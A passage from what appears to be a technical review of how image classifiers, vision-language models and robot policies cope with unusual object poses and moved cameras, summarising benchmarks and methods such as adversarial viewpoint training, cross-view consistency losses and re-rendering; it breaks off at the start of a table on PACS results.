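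Real footage was much easier to recognize than rendered images. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from CO3D, a collection of videos that crowd workers made by walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy on these frames was 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same ten categories. Someone who walks around an object rarely sees it from below or upside down, so this test covers milder changes than the rendered one. Accuracy fell far more on ObjectNet, for which workers also turned the objects.

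### People compared with networks

An error on an unusual pose doesn't always show a weakness in the network, because the object may be hard for people to identify too. A jeep seen from below, for example, could be almost any car. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) therefore gave people and models the same test in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*.

The researchers rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of ImageNet object without a background. Noisy Student then classified each object in 180 random rotations. For each object, the researchers kept an upright view, a rotated view that Noisy Student classified correctly, and a rotated view that it misclassified. Six objects had no misclassified view, so the set contains 147 images. Each image came with two possible labels, the correct one and a wrong one from Noisy Student's own guesses, so random guessing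 would be right 50% of the time.

Twenty-four people took part. Half saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by half a second of flickering coloured noise to interrupt processing. They then saw the same images again with no time limit and took two seconds on average to answer. No one saw the same object in more than one pose, since recognising it once would have made it easier to recognise in the next pose.

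The five vision networks chose whichever of the two labels had the higher output. Six vision-language models received the image and both labels in a prompt. SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, picked the label that matched the image better. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
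| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

People with enough time recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones, while the vision networks' accuracy fell by over 30 points. The same networks scored 91% to 100% on objects only 10° from upright, so the artificial look of the images doesn't explain the drop.

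The Gemini models were the exception and scored close to people. Ollikka and colleagues offer several possible reasons. A vision-language model can use both labels while interpreting the image, which an ordinary classifier can't do. Gemini may also have trained on more images of rotated objects, or even on these objects, whose 3D models were available online. With only 96 rotated images, Claude 3 Opus's score could not be distinguished from guessing. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

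When people saw an image for only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects fell to about the level of the vision networks. Earlier research suggests that signals pass through the visual system mostly in one direction for about the first 80 milliseconds, and that feedback between its areas starts later. If people need this feedback to recognise an object in an unusual pose, the burst of noise would stop them from recognising it. The vision networks have no feedback and do the same amount of computation for every image. But people may simply need more time to gather evidence from a noisy signal, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

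The match between networks and people given little time depends partly on the choice of images. Noisy Student had misclassified nearly half of the rotated images, and other networks tend to fail on the same ones. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the images that Noisy Student had got right and 54.2% on the rest, whereas people's accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Ollikka and colleagues put Noisy Student's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. If the test had contained that share of hard images, the networks would have averaged about 76%, which is somewhat better than people did in 40 milliseconds but far below what people did with no time limit.

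People and networks also made different mistakes. To measure this, the team used error consistency,

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 0.7·0.7 + 0.3·0.3 = 58% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is 0.5. The vision networks were significantly more consistent with one another than with people who had 40 milliseconds, though the wrong labels came from a similar network, which may have made their errors more alike.

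All five networks labelled a stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it. Most people mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, but the networks identified it correctly, presumably from the pattern on its surface. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people, even when hurried, rely more on an object's overall structure, while networks rely more on its details. This fits the research on shape and texture, but they point out that a proper test would vary the texture of the 3D objects separately from their structure.

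### How features change with the viewpoint

Michalkiewicz and colleagues measured how features respond to small changes of viewpoint in nine pretrained models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt. For a view v and a set N of neighbouring views, they define

instability(v) = (1/|N|) Σ d(f(v), f(u)), summed over the views u in N,

where d is the cosine distance, or one minus the cosine similarity. If the features have a similarity of 0.98 with one neighbouring view and 0.94 with the other, the instability is (0.02 + 0.06)/2 = 0.04. The team computed this score for CO3D and for 8,200 household products, rendered every 5° around a full circle. They called a view unstable if its score was in the top 3% for that model and dataset, so the method can't show which model has the most unstable views.

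Unstable views were either accidental or unfamiliar. An accidental view hides the object's three-dimensional structure, as when a painting is exactly edge-on to the camera. An unfamiliar view shows more of the structure, but from an angle rare in the training data. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses CLIP as its image encoder, described a dresser in an accidental view as a book and a mattress in an unfamiliar view as a computer.

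The nine models agreed moderately on which views were accidental, with an average overlap (intersection over union) of 0.52, but hardly agreed on which were unfamiliar, where the overlap was 0.12. This makes sense because geometry determines whether a view is accidental, while familiarity depends on each model's training data. However, automatic clustering separated the two kinds, and it matched a person's judgement of accidental views only 78.3% of the time on average.

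They then trained a simple classifier on each model's features and tested it on new objects. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the models.

| | Products, stable | Products, unfamiliar | Products, accidental | CO3D, stable | CO3D, unfamiliar | CO3D, accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.6 | 74.0 | 63.2 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 77.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 99.1 | 88.4 | 79.3 | 99.7 | 96.5 | 87.3 |
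| DINOv2 | 95.3 | 76.4 | 72.2 | 98.9 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| SigLIP | 96.0 | 81.8 | 73.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 81.2 |

All four models were least accurate on accidental views, but differences in viewpoint don't fully explain the accuracy gaps between the three groups of views. The groups contain different mixtures of objects, and each model's own features determined which views went into which group. On CO3D, blur and occlusion also made some frames unstable.

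CLIP did far worse when it matched images directly to category names. The right product category was among its top five predictions for 68.7% of stable views, 42.6% of unfamiliar ones and 3.0% of accidental ones. The trained classifier may have done better on accidental views by learning which categories usually appear as a thin strip.

Low instability doesn't guarantee good recognition, since a feature that never changes has an instability of zero but can't distinguish one object from another. Small changes between neighboring views can also add up, so a feature may be very different after a quarter turn.

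In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested seven image encoders on these larger changes. Their method stores the features of small patches from reference images with each patch's correct label, such as "sofa" or "background". For every patch in a new view, it finds the 30 stored patches with the most similar features and combines their labels. The method involves no training, so the result depends directly on how well the features match across views.

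The images show 15 kinds of object at seven camera angles from 0° to 90°, measured from the first frame of each video. At the easiest of four difficulty levels, the memory held views at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, and the test used the angles in between. At the hardest level, the memory held only the 0° view. The table gives mIoU out of 100.

| | Easiest | Hardest | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 80.9 | 77.3 | 3.6 |
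| DINOv2 | 76.3 | 72.8 | 3.5 |
| CLIP | 75.5 | 70.1 | 5.4 |
| DINO | 78.2 | 68.6 | 9.6 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 65.3 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| SigLIP2 | 56.4 | 48.1 | 8.3 |
| TIPS | 66.7 | 46.2 | 20.5 |

The three DINO models learn from images without captions, partly by matching features across altered copies of the same image. Lilova and colleagues suggest that this training makes the models' features more stable. That explanation is less certain because CLIP, which learned from captions, still beat the original DINO at the hardest level.

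The study also tested for a breaking point, defined as a loss of at least 10% of a model's 0° score within one 15° step. Only TIPS had one, at 30°. The other models declined more gradually, with the steepest losses at the smallest angles.

These losses are small compared with those on unusual poses, but the task is easier. The camera moves at most a quarter of the way around an object, and the same objects apparently appear in both the memory and the test, so colour and surface texture can help match the patches. The results are good evidence that DINOv3's features can link two views of the same sofa, but they don't show that DINOv3 would recognise an unfamiliar sofa lying on its back.

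### Stating an object's orientation

A model that is good at recognising a chair from any angle may be poor at telling which way it faces, and vice versa, because the first task requires invariance to rotation and the second requires equivariance.

*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested the second ability with 12 vision-language models. Its benchmark, OR-Bench, uses turntable photographs of 73 products, so the exact angle between any two views is known. The table gives accuracy in percent on five of OR-Bench's eight tasks. Guessing gives 33.3% on the second and third tasks and 11.1% on the fourth.

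| | Has it rotated? | Below, at or above 90°? | Small, medium or large? | Exact angle, nine options | Which view follows a given rotation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9 | 40.3 | 53.1 | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 99.2 | 37.9 | 42.0 | 27.2 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.6 | 37.0 | 40.7 | 24.7 | 32.8 |
| People | 100 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 56.5 | 87.2 |

The models could detect that an object had turned but were poor at estimating how far. People also found exact angles difficult, but their errors were usually small, such as confusing 30° with 45°. Three open models that the team examined more closely chose 0°, 90° or 180° in 92% to almost 100% of their multiple-choice answers, although those angles were correct only a third of the time. This preference remained when the team removed the images, so it seems to come mostly from language. The images did help the models recognise when the angle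 was zero.

In *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses across a wider range of questions. They gave 24 models 33,656 multiple-choice questions about which way objects face, how far they have turned and how they are oriented relative to one another. The best scores were 54.2% on coarse questions, such as whether a car faces the camera, and 45.0% on questions requiring finer measurements. Accuracy was about 30% lower on tasks involving rotation than on tasks about a fixed pose.

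Vision-language models can fail to state how far a picture is rotated even when their image encoders retain that information. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) tested whether the encoder discards orientation before the language model can use it. They rotated pictures in-plane in steps of 1° and trained a linear formula to predict the sine and cosine of the angle from the encoder features of four models that failed to state it. (Predicting the angle itself would treat 359° and 1° as far apart.) The formula's average error was under 3°.

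This shows that the features change with the angle in a regular way, but the test was easy. The team fitted a separate formula to each set of pictures and tested it on other rotations of the same pictures, so most test angles were within about a degree of a training angle. A language model would need to estimate the orientation of objects it has never seen at any known angle.

Wang and colleagues ran this harder test for rotation in depth, using objects that their linear classifier hadn't trained on. The classifier had to tell small, medium and large rotations apart using the features from which each model produces its answer. It scored between 15 and 32 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The models' own answers scored 17 to 19 points lower. The models therefore don't use some of the information about angle that these features contain, but much of the information about angle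 is also missing from the features or hard to extract.

### Robots with a moved camera

A robot policy turns camera images into movements, so a change of camera can cause errors even if the policy recognises every object. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 200 pixels and a cup stands 1 m in front of it and 10 cm to the right. The cup appears 200·0.10/1 = 20 pixels right of the image centre. If someone moves the camera 5 cm to the right, the cup appears only 10 pixels from the centre. A policy that learned to treat 10 pixels as 5 cm will reach 5 cm too far to the left, although neither the cup nor the robot has moved. The policy could avoid this error by judging the distance between the cup and the gripper, if both are in view, but training with a fixed camera does not require it to learn this.

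*LIBERO-Plus* (2025), by Fei, Wang and colleagues, tests vision-language-action models on simulated tabletop tasks. These policies receive camera images and a written instruction and output the robot arm's movements. They train only on the standard version of the tasks. According to *DIVA* (2026), which uses the same test, it contains 10,030 variants, each changing one of seven factors. The camera variants change the camera's position, direction or field of view. The table gives the number of variants and the success rates, in percent, of OpenVLA and a later version, OpenVLA-OFT.

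| What changes | Variants | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1,599 | 0.8 | 56.4 |
| Robot's starting position | 1,550 | 3.5 | 31.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 23.0 | 79.5 |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 8.1 | 88.7 |
| Background textures | 1,076 | 34.8 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 15.2 | 75.8 |
| Arrangement of objects | 1,525 | 28.5 | 74.2 |

New textures barely affected OpenVLA-OFT, but moving the camera made it much less reliable, so robustness to one kind of change was again a poor predictor of robustness to another. Under camera changes, its success rate ranged from 38.7% to 88.3% across groups of tasks.

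Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) summarise the benchmark's result in *AnyCamVLA* as a fall from over 90% to below 30%. That is not true of OpenVLA-OFT, but it is true of some policies. For example, the baseline policy in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) succeeded 91.1% of the time with the usual camera and 16.8% of the time on the camera variants.

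Newer policies do better, but the camera remains a weak point. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its own policy succeeded 94.1% of the time with changed backgrounds but only 60.9% with changed cameras, where the best competitor reached about 76%. The paper's overall success rate of 87.8% is hard to reconcile with its results for the separate factors, because even perfect performance under image noise would give only about 83% with the standard mix of variants.

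Performance depends on how far the camera moves and which camera moves. Heo and colleagues tested π-0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on the original LIBERO tasks with three sizes of camera shift. The largest shifts moved the main camera by up to 15 cm and turned it by up to 60°. The table gives success rates in percent.

| | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
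| Main camera, all tasks | 92.4 | 72.2 | 45.0 |
| Main camera, long tasks | 85.6 | 46.8 | 14.6 |
| Wrist camera, long tasks | 40.8 | 39.8 | 5.2 |

Performance dropped more on long tasks, probably because they give the robot more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from. Moving the camera on the robot's wrist reduced performance the most. This camera shows the gripper and the object at close range, so π-0.5 probably relies on it for precise movements. Heo and colleagues observed that a shift of 3 cm could halve the success rate.

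*VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi et al., 2026) tested π-0.5 on harder simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Its success rate was 48.88% with the camera positions used in training and 32.88% with new ones. On a real robot, it fell from 41.67% to 13.33% over three tasks: moving a cube into a bowl, stacking three cubes, and passing a test tube between hands and inserting it into a rack. These percentages match 25 and 8 successes in 60 attempts, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

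## Methods for making features stable across viewpoints

Policies that fail when a camera moves were often trained with the camera in only one position, so the simplest remedy is to train on more views. Other methods search for the views that most reduce performance, penalise a network for responding differently to two views of the same scene, or use the camera's geometry directly.

### Training on many viewpoints

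Ordinary photo collections contain few images of many combinations of category and viewpoint, such as chairs seen from below. A network could cope with these gaps if it learned the effect of viewpoint separately from the look of each category. If it instead learns each common view as a separate pattern, seeing tables from below won't help it recognize chairs from below. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes how Madan and colleagues addressed this problem by using digital objects and scenes to create more varied combinations of category and viewpoint.

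An experiment by Heo and colleagues suggests that robustness to viewpoint doesn't transfer easily between robot tasks. They fine-tuned the policy π-0.5 on demonstrations re-rendered from many camera positions, using one, five or all ten of the long LIBERO tasks. Fine-tuning on one task made the policy worse from new viewpoints on the other nine. Part of this loss may be ordinary forgetting, because success from the original viewpoint also declined during fine-tuning, even with all ten tasks.

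Fine-tuning on varied views worked much better when it covered every LIBERO task. It raised success under large shifts of the main camera from 45.0% to 86.2%, but lowered success under small shifts from 92.4% to 87.6%.

The training views also have to be close together. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained π0, the predecessor of π-0.5, with cameras spaced evenly around a half circle and tested it at angles in between. It succeeded 33.2% of the time when the cameras were 15° apart, 25.5% at 30° and 16.8% at 45°. The wider spacings probably also meant less training data, since the team collected 100 demonstrations per task at each camera position. All the test angles were within the trained range, where one would expect the method to do best.

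A model trained on many views does not need depth or camera position when in use, but collecting its training data takes more work. A simulator can replay a demonstration from any angle, while recording several views of a real robot requires several cameras or repeated demonstrations.

### Adversarial viewpoint training

Most random views of an object are easy, so a network learns little from them. Adversarial viewpoint training looks for the difficult ones. Alcorn and colleagues had tried this with rendered 3D models, but according to Ruan and colleagues it helped only on the objects used in training. Their own method, VIAT, solves

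min over W of Σᵢ max over pᵢ of { E[L(f_W(R(v)), yᵢ)] + λ·H(pᵢ) },

where W stands for the classifier's weights, v is a viewpoint drawn from the distribution pᵢ, R(v) is a picture of object i from that viewpoint, yᵢ is its label and L is the classification loss. The inner maximisation finds viewpoints that the classifier gets wrong, and the outer minimisation trains the classifier on them. H is the entropy of the distribution, which is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out. Without it, the search could settle on one bad angle and the classifier would learn to handle only that angle.

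To render new views, the team first trains a neural radiance field for each object, a small network that learns the colour and density at every point in space from pictures with known camera positions. Six numbers define a viewpoint, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. Because a chair can be hard to recognise from several unrelated directions, the team represents the difficult viewpoints with a mixture of 15 bell curves. Each step of the search draws 100 viewpoints from this mixture, renders them, measures the classifier's loss and moves the curves towards the viewpoints with the highest loss.

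Repeating the whole search for every object would take too long, so after the first pass through the data, the team updates only one object per class in each pass and sometimes borrows the difficult viewpoints of another object in the same class. Borrowing works because objects in the same class, such as sofas, tend to be hard to recognise from similar angles. The extended version of the paper, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), reports that the search is 160 times faster than ViewFool.

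The dataset has 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 ImageNet classes, with nine per class for training and one for testing. Training used one rendered image for every 32 ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent on ordinary photographs and on difficult views of the test objects. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Rendered views in training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, difficult views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, difficult views |
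|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 9.0 | 92.9 | 29.1 |
| Common views | 85.8 | 19.3 | 92.8 | 46.5 |
| Random views | 85.8 | 33.5 | 92.8 | 67.3 |
| Adversarial views | 85.7 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 83.1 |

Adversarial views helped far more than random ones and barely reduced accuracy on photographs. But the gains were much smaller on images from other sources. Among these, accuracy rose most on two viewpoint test sets, from 28.2% to 39.0% on ImageNet-V, which came from the team behind ViewFool, and from 57.4% to 65.9% on MIRO, a set of multi-view pictures of 120 objects. On ObjectNet, it rose only from 35.9% to 37.4%. That gain may have little to do with viewpoint, because accuracy rose about as much on ImageNet-R, from 45.1% to 46.5%, and ImageNet-R mainly tests changes of style.

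Ruan and colleagues also compared their ViT-B/16 with 40 other networks on ImageNet-V+, a set of about 100,000 difficult views. It scored 75.5%, and the best of the others scored 29.4%. This comparison favors VIAT because ImageNet-V+ appears to show the same 1,000 objects, most of which were also used to train the VIAT network.

The search for difficult views used the same limits on camera angle in training and testing, so the main results don't show what happens outside those limits. The pictures of each object came from the upper hemisphere, which leaves out views from below, such as the underside of a chair. Some of the worst views may also be accidental and hide an object's structure, so a classifier may get better at guessing which object appears as a thin strip without learning better features.

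### Matching features between two views

Training on added views penalizes a network for wrong answers on each image separately. A consistency loss also penalizes it for responding differently to two images of the same scene, so the loss requires paired views taken at the same moment from different positions.

Sun, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*, applied this to robots that follow written directions through a building. They started from ETPNav, an existing policy that takes 12 colour images and 12 depth images covering a full circle. For each training scene, the simulator also rendered the view from a camera moved up or down by as much as 0.5 m and tilted by as much as 30°. The loss for a feature q from the usual camera is

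L = −log( e^s(q, k⁺) / (e^s(q, k⁺) + Σ e^s(q, k⁻)) ),

where s is cosine similarity, k⁺ is the feature of the same view from the moved camera, and each k⁻ is a feature from another scene or from the opposite direction. Suppose q has a similarity of 0.9 with its match and 0.5 and 0.2 with two mismatches. The loss is 0.77. Raising the first similarity to 1 reduces the loss to 0.72, while lowering the other two to 0 reduces it to 0.60. The mismatches rule out the useless solution of giving every image the same feature.

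The second part of the method matches outputs instead of features. ETPNav contains a module that proposes places to walk to next. A frozen copy of this module receives the usual view, and a partly trainable copy receives the moved view and learns to make the same proposals. The table shows how often, in percent, the robot reached its destination in buildings not used in training.

| | Moved cameras | Usual camera |
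|---|---|---|
| Original ETPNav | 46.8 | 56.7 |
| Retrained on varied views | 49.8 | 57.9 |
| Retrained, features matched | 49.7 | 58.2 |
| Retrained, proposals matched | 52.6 | 57.6 |
| Retrained, both matched | 54.6 | 58.3 |

Matching the features did not affect success under moved cameras unless the team also matched the proposals. This may be because later parts of the policy can still react to small differences that remain in the features.

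To test the method beyond its trained range, Sun and colleagues trained another version with camera shifts of up to 0.4 m and 20°, then tested it at 0.5 m and 30°. With the camera low and tilted one way, its success rate was 47.5%, compared with 36.3% for ETPNav and 50.2% for the version trained on the full range. With the camera high and tilted the other way, the two trained versions performed equally well. This is encouraging, but the test went only 0.1 m and 10° past the trained limits.

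The extra training took 48 hours, on top of about 11.5 days for ETPNav. The policy doesn't need the camera's position, but it does need depth, which the team's real robot measured with a laser scanner. In 25 attempts at each location, the robot's success rate rose from 28% to 44% in an office and from 20% to 48% in a lounge.

### Matching actions between two views

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* applies the consistency loss to the robot's actions. Its policy, a version of π-0.5, produces an action by starting from random noise and moving step by step towards a sensible movement. During training, it sees a mixture of noise ε and the demonstrated action a, and predicts the direction u = ε − a. Let v₀ be its prediction from the usual camera and v₁ its prediction from the moved one. The loss is

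L = ½(‖v₀ − u‖² + ‖v₁ − u‖²) + λ‖v₁ − v₀‖².

The first two terms of the loss pull both predictions towards the same target, and the last, a consistency term, increases only the penalty on disagreement between them. If u is the target, m is the mean of the two predictions and δ is half their difference, the first two terms together equal ‖m − u‖² + ‖δ‖² and the consistency term equals 4λ‖δ‖². For example, with a target of 1 and predictions of 1.3 and 0.9, the mean is off by 0.1 and δ is 0.2, so the first two terms give 0.01 + 0.04, and the consistency term adds only to the 0.04. In the actual setup, with λ = 0.1, it made the penalty on disagreement about 2.8 times as large.

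The researchers made 338,575 pairs of images by resetting a simulator to the same moment and rendering it from two cameras. On the camera variants of LIBERO-Plus, a policy trained only with the usual camera succeeded 16.8% of the time. Training on the pairs without the consistency term raised this to 79.8%, and adding the term raised it to 87.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the varied views. The extra 7.4 points are unlikely to be due to chance, since the worst of three runs with the term beat the best of three without it by about six points. Success with the usual camera did not fall.

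The team had first tried supplying the policy with features that were already stable across views. This gave 15.3%, no better than training with one camera. Replacing these features with constant ones, or with features from other scenes, gave similar results, so the policy was apparently not using them. Stable features do not help if the policy can base its actions on other features that change with the view.

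When the team withheld some camera positions from training, the consistency term helped beyond the trained range for movement around the table, distance and camera direction, but not for height. After training on pairs with an elevation of 8°, the policy did worse at 15° than a policy trained without the term. Restricting the range also reduced success with the usual camera.

On a real robot, three synchronised cameras supplied the pairs. From three new camera positions, the consistency term raised the number of successes from 48 to 67 out of 90 attempts, while from the familiar positions there were 80 successes without it and 79 with it. The hardest task was taking headphones off a stand, where successes from new positions rose from 5 to 14 out of 30. Most of the failures came from small errors in aligning the gripper when the thin headband was hard to see, and consistency can't restore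 information that the camera doesn't capture.

In use, the policy needs only one ordinary camera, without depth data or the camera's position. The image pairs for training are hard to obtain because most existing robot datasets were not filmed by several cameras at once.

### Rotation-equivariant layers

Researchers can also build geometry into a network instead of having the network learn it from examples. Cohen and Welling introduced group equivariant convolutional networks in 2016. A simple version applies each filter in four orientations, 90° apart. Suppose one filter's strongest responses to a picture in these orientations are (5, 1, 0, 2). Turning the picture by 90° moves each response to the next orientation, giving (2, 5, 1, 0). The list is equivariant, and its maximum, 5, is invariant. The network needs neither extra training images nor the camera's position, but it computes four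 times as many responses per filter.

This exact guarantee depends on knowing in advance where every pixel will go, which is possible for rotation in the image plane but not for rotation in depth. A chair and a life-size cardboard photograph of it can produce exactly the same picture from the front, but after a quarter turn the chair shows its side and the cardboard shows a thin edge. No fixed operation on the first picture can produce both results, so no layer can be exactly equivariant to this turn for every object. Invariance to in-plane rotation doesn't help, because a side view is not a rotated copy of a front view. Amplitude exchange can't imitate a turn in depth either, since it keeps the phases and can't add surfaces that were hidden.

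### Re-rendering the training view

If a policy works only from one camera position, another option is to give it the image that a camera in that position would have taken. AnyCamVLA, by Heo and colleagues, does this without changing the policy. A separate network takes the current images, along with the positions and lens settings of the current and training cameras, and renders the scene from the training viewpoint.

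The table compares ways of doing this on the long LIBERO tasks, with success in percent for three sizes of camera shift.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No re-rendering | 85.6 | 46.8 | 14.6 |
| Flat warp | 74.6 | 9.6 | 10.8 |
| Reprojection with true depth | 85.2 | 84.6 | 73.4 |
| Learned re-rendering, not tuned | 65.4 | 20.0 | 14.2 |
| Learned re-rendering, tuned | 91.0 | 88.6 | 86.2 |

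The flat warp assumes that everything lies at table height. It puts the tabletop in the right place but misplaces the robot arm and anything else above the table, which made the policy perform worse than with no correction. Using the simulator's true depth for each pixel fixed most of this. The learned method did better still, probably because it fills in hidden areas more realistically. It had learned from videos of real rooms, so the team had to tune it on 491 simulated scenes before it worked in simulation. The original version worked on the real robot without tuning.

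Across all the LIBERO tasks, AnyCamVLA raised the success rate under main-camera shifts from 69.9% to 94.5%, compared with 87.2% for fine-tuning on varied views. It needs no new demonstrations or depth sensor, but it does need calibrated cameras. Rendering two views took about 37 milliseconds. For handheld cameras, the team tracked the camera's position using printed markers on the table. The method can fail when there is only one camera, when the new view is far from the training view, or when something blocks much of the scene. Heo and colleagues don't report separate results for views outside the range used to tune the renderer.

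Features that contain 3D information can still be unstable when the viewpoint changes. GeoAwareVLA, which Heo and colleagues used for comparison, takes its features from a network trained to infer 3D structure from several images. It succeeded 86.1% of the time when the main camera moved, but only 5.2% when the wrist camera moved. Heo and colleagues suspect that the policy represented everything relative to the wrist camera, so moving that camera misaligned the whole scene.

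### Giving or predicting the camera position

VersaCamVLA, by Han and colleagues, gives the policy the location of each camera. For every pixel, it supplies six numbers that describe the line along which the camera sees that pixel. An encoder combines the images and these lines into a fixed number of tokens, however many cameras there are. The encoder learns to do this by predicting what other cameras would show, including the edges and the type of object at each point. The camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves constantly and so provides many views.

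The team trained VersaCamVLA with the usual camera positions, then changed the direction, distance and tilt of the cameras. In simulation, its success rate was 53.4% with the usual positions and 52.6% with new ones, while π-0.5's fell by 16 points. Without the wrist-camera views, VersaCamVLA's success rate with new positions dropped to 48.8%, so those views explain only a small part of its lead. On the real robot, it succeeded 58.3% of the time with a new camera position, compared with 13.3% for π-0.5. The method doesn't need depth data, but it needs the exact position and lens settings of every camera, and this information could become wrong if a camera is knocked and nobody notices.

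CamVLA, by Li and colleagues, avoids this by estimating the camera's position from the image. It predicts the robot's movement as seen from the camera, and separately predicts how the camera is turned relative to the robot. It then converts the movement by

Δp_robot = R·Δp_camera,

where R is the predicted rotation. If the camera is turned by 30° about the vertical, a movement of 10 cm to the right in the image becomes 8.7 cm along one of the robot's axes and 5 cm along another. An error in the camera's estimated location makes no difference, because a movement is the difference between two positions and the error cancels. An error in its rotation does matter. When the team turned the real cameras by 15°, the estimated rotation was off by 9.4°, enough to displace the end of a 10 cm movement by about 1.6 cm.

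CamVLA needs calibrated cameras during training but only one ordinary image at run time, and it adds about a millisecond to each prediction. With training cameras every 15°, it raised π0's success rate at the angles in between from 33.2% to 51.4%. With cameras every 45°, it reached only 21.2%. Supplying the true camera position raised this only to 26.3%, so most of the remaining failures came from features that were still unreliable at unfamiliar angles, rather than from errors in estimating the camera's position.

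The real-robot results are less clear evidence of stability. When the cameras turned by 15°, CamVLA's success rate fell from 79.0% to 29.3% and π0's from 63.3% to 16.0%. CamVLA was better throughout and kept a larger share of its original success rate, but it lost about as many percentage points as π0. Beyond 15°, both performed poorly.

The scores of these robot methods aren't directly comparable because the tests used different tasks and camera shifts. The tests of action consistency and CamVLA also removed the wrist camera, while AnyCamVLA and VersaCamVLA could use it.

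### The cost of too much invariance

In many typefaces, a 9 is an upside-down 6. A network that takes the maximum over all orientations gives both digits the same feature, so it can't distinguish them. With the four filter responses from before, a 6 might give (5, 1, 0, 2), and a 9 would then give (0, 2, 5, 1). The maximum is 5 for both, but the full lists differ. Keeping the equivariant list until the final layers preserves the information the digit classifier needs. Another solution is to train only on small rotations, so that the network recognizes a tilted 6 without treating it as a 9.

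A robot faces the same problem with pose. To pick up a cup by its handle, it has to know which way the handle points, but it should make the same physical movement wherever the camera is. Moving the camera around the cup can give the same view of it as turning the cup, and only the surroundings show which has happened. Training on pairs of images from two cameras teaches a policy to ignore the camera's position, but using pairs that show the cup before and after someone turns it would teach the policy to ignore which way the handle points.

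The action-consistency experiments show that pairing the wrong images can be very harmful. In one control, the researchers kept the correct action for every image but applied the consistency term to images of different moments. Success on the camera variants fell from 87.2% to 25.8%, and success with the usual camera fell to 50.8%. For example, if the correct action is +1 in one situation and −1 in another, and the policy gets both right from both cameras, the penalty for correctly matched pairs is zero. For random pairs, it is zero half the time and 2² = 4 the other half, an average of 2. The policy can reduce this penalty only by making its actions in the two situations more alike, which means ignoring the visual information that distinguishes them.

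Even when the pairs are correct, a consistency term that is too strong can reduce success. In early experiments with a simpler version of the method, success on the camera variants was about 81% with the term's weight λ at 0.05 or 0.10, 73.6% at 0.20 and 68.1% at 0.50. Those runs also shifted and cropped the two images independently, which may have made agreement harder to reach without losing useful detail. Applying the same shift and crop to both images raised success from 80.9% to 84.9% at λ = 0.10.

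## What larger and more varied training data contributes

Much of the success of the multi-view methods came from training images that covered more camera positions. The same idea applies to style, since a varied enough set of training images will include drawings and paintings. CLIP and the DINO models take this approach furthest, although neither was designed specifically to handle changes of style.

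### How CLIP and DINO models learn

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training makes each image's vector similar to its own caption's vector and dissimilar to the vectors of the other captions in the batch. Sun and colleagues used the same kind of loss to match two camera views.

To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a lion" and "a sketch of a lion", and picks the class whose phrases match best. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. A photograph and a drawing of a lion often both have "lion" in their captions, which makes their features more similar. But captions also include words such as "drawing" and "painting", so training also encourages CLIP to keep information about style.

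DINO models learn from images alone. The basic method cuts several crops out of one image and alters their colours. A student network receives a small crop and learns to produce the same output as a teacher network that receives a larger one. As in FACT, the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. The training does not pair photographs of lions with drawings of them, so features that work for both must emerge without explicit matching.

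### Results on PACS and DomainNet

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, tested both families on PACS. They left the image encoders unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on three domains, then tested it on the fourth. The table gives accuracy in percent for each test domain.

| | Art | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
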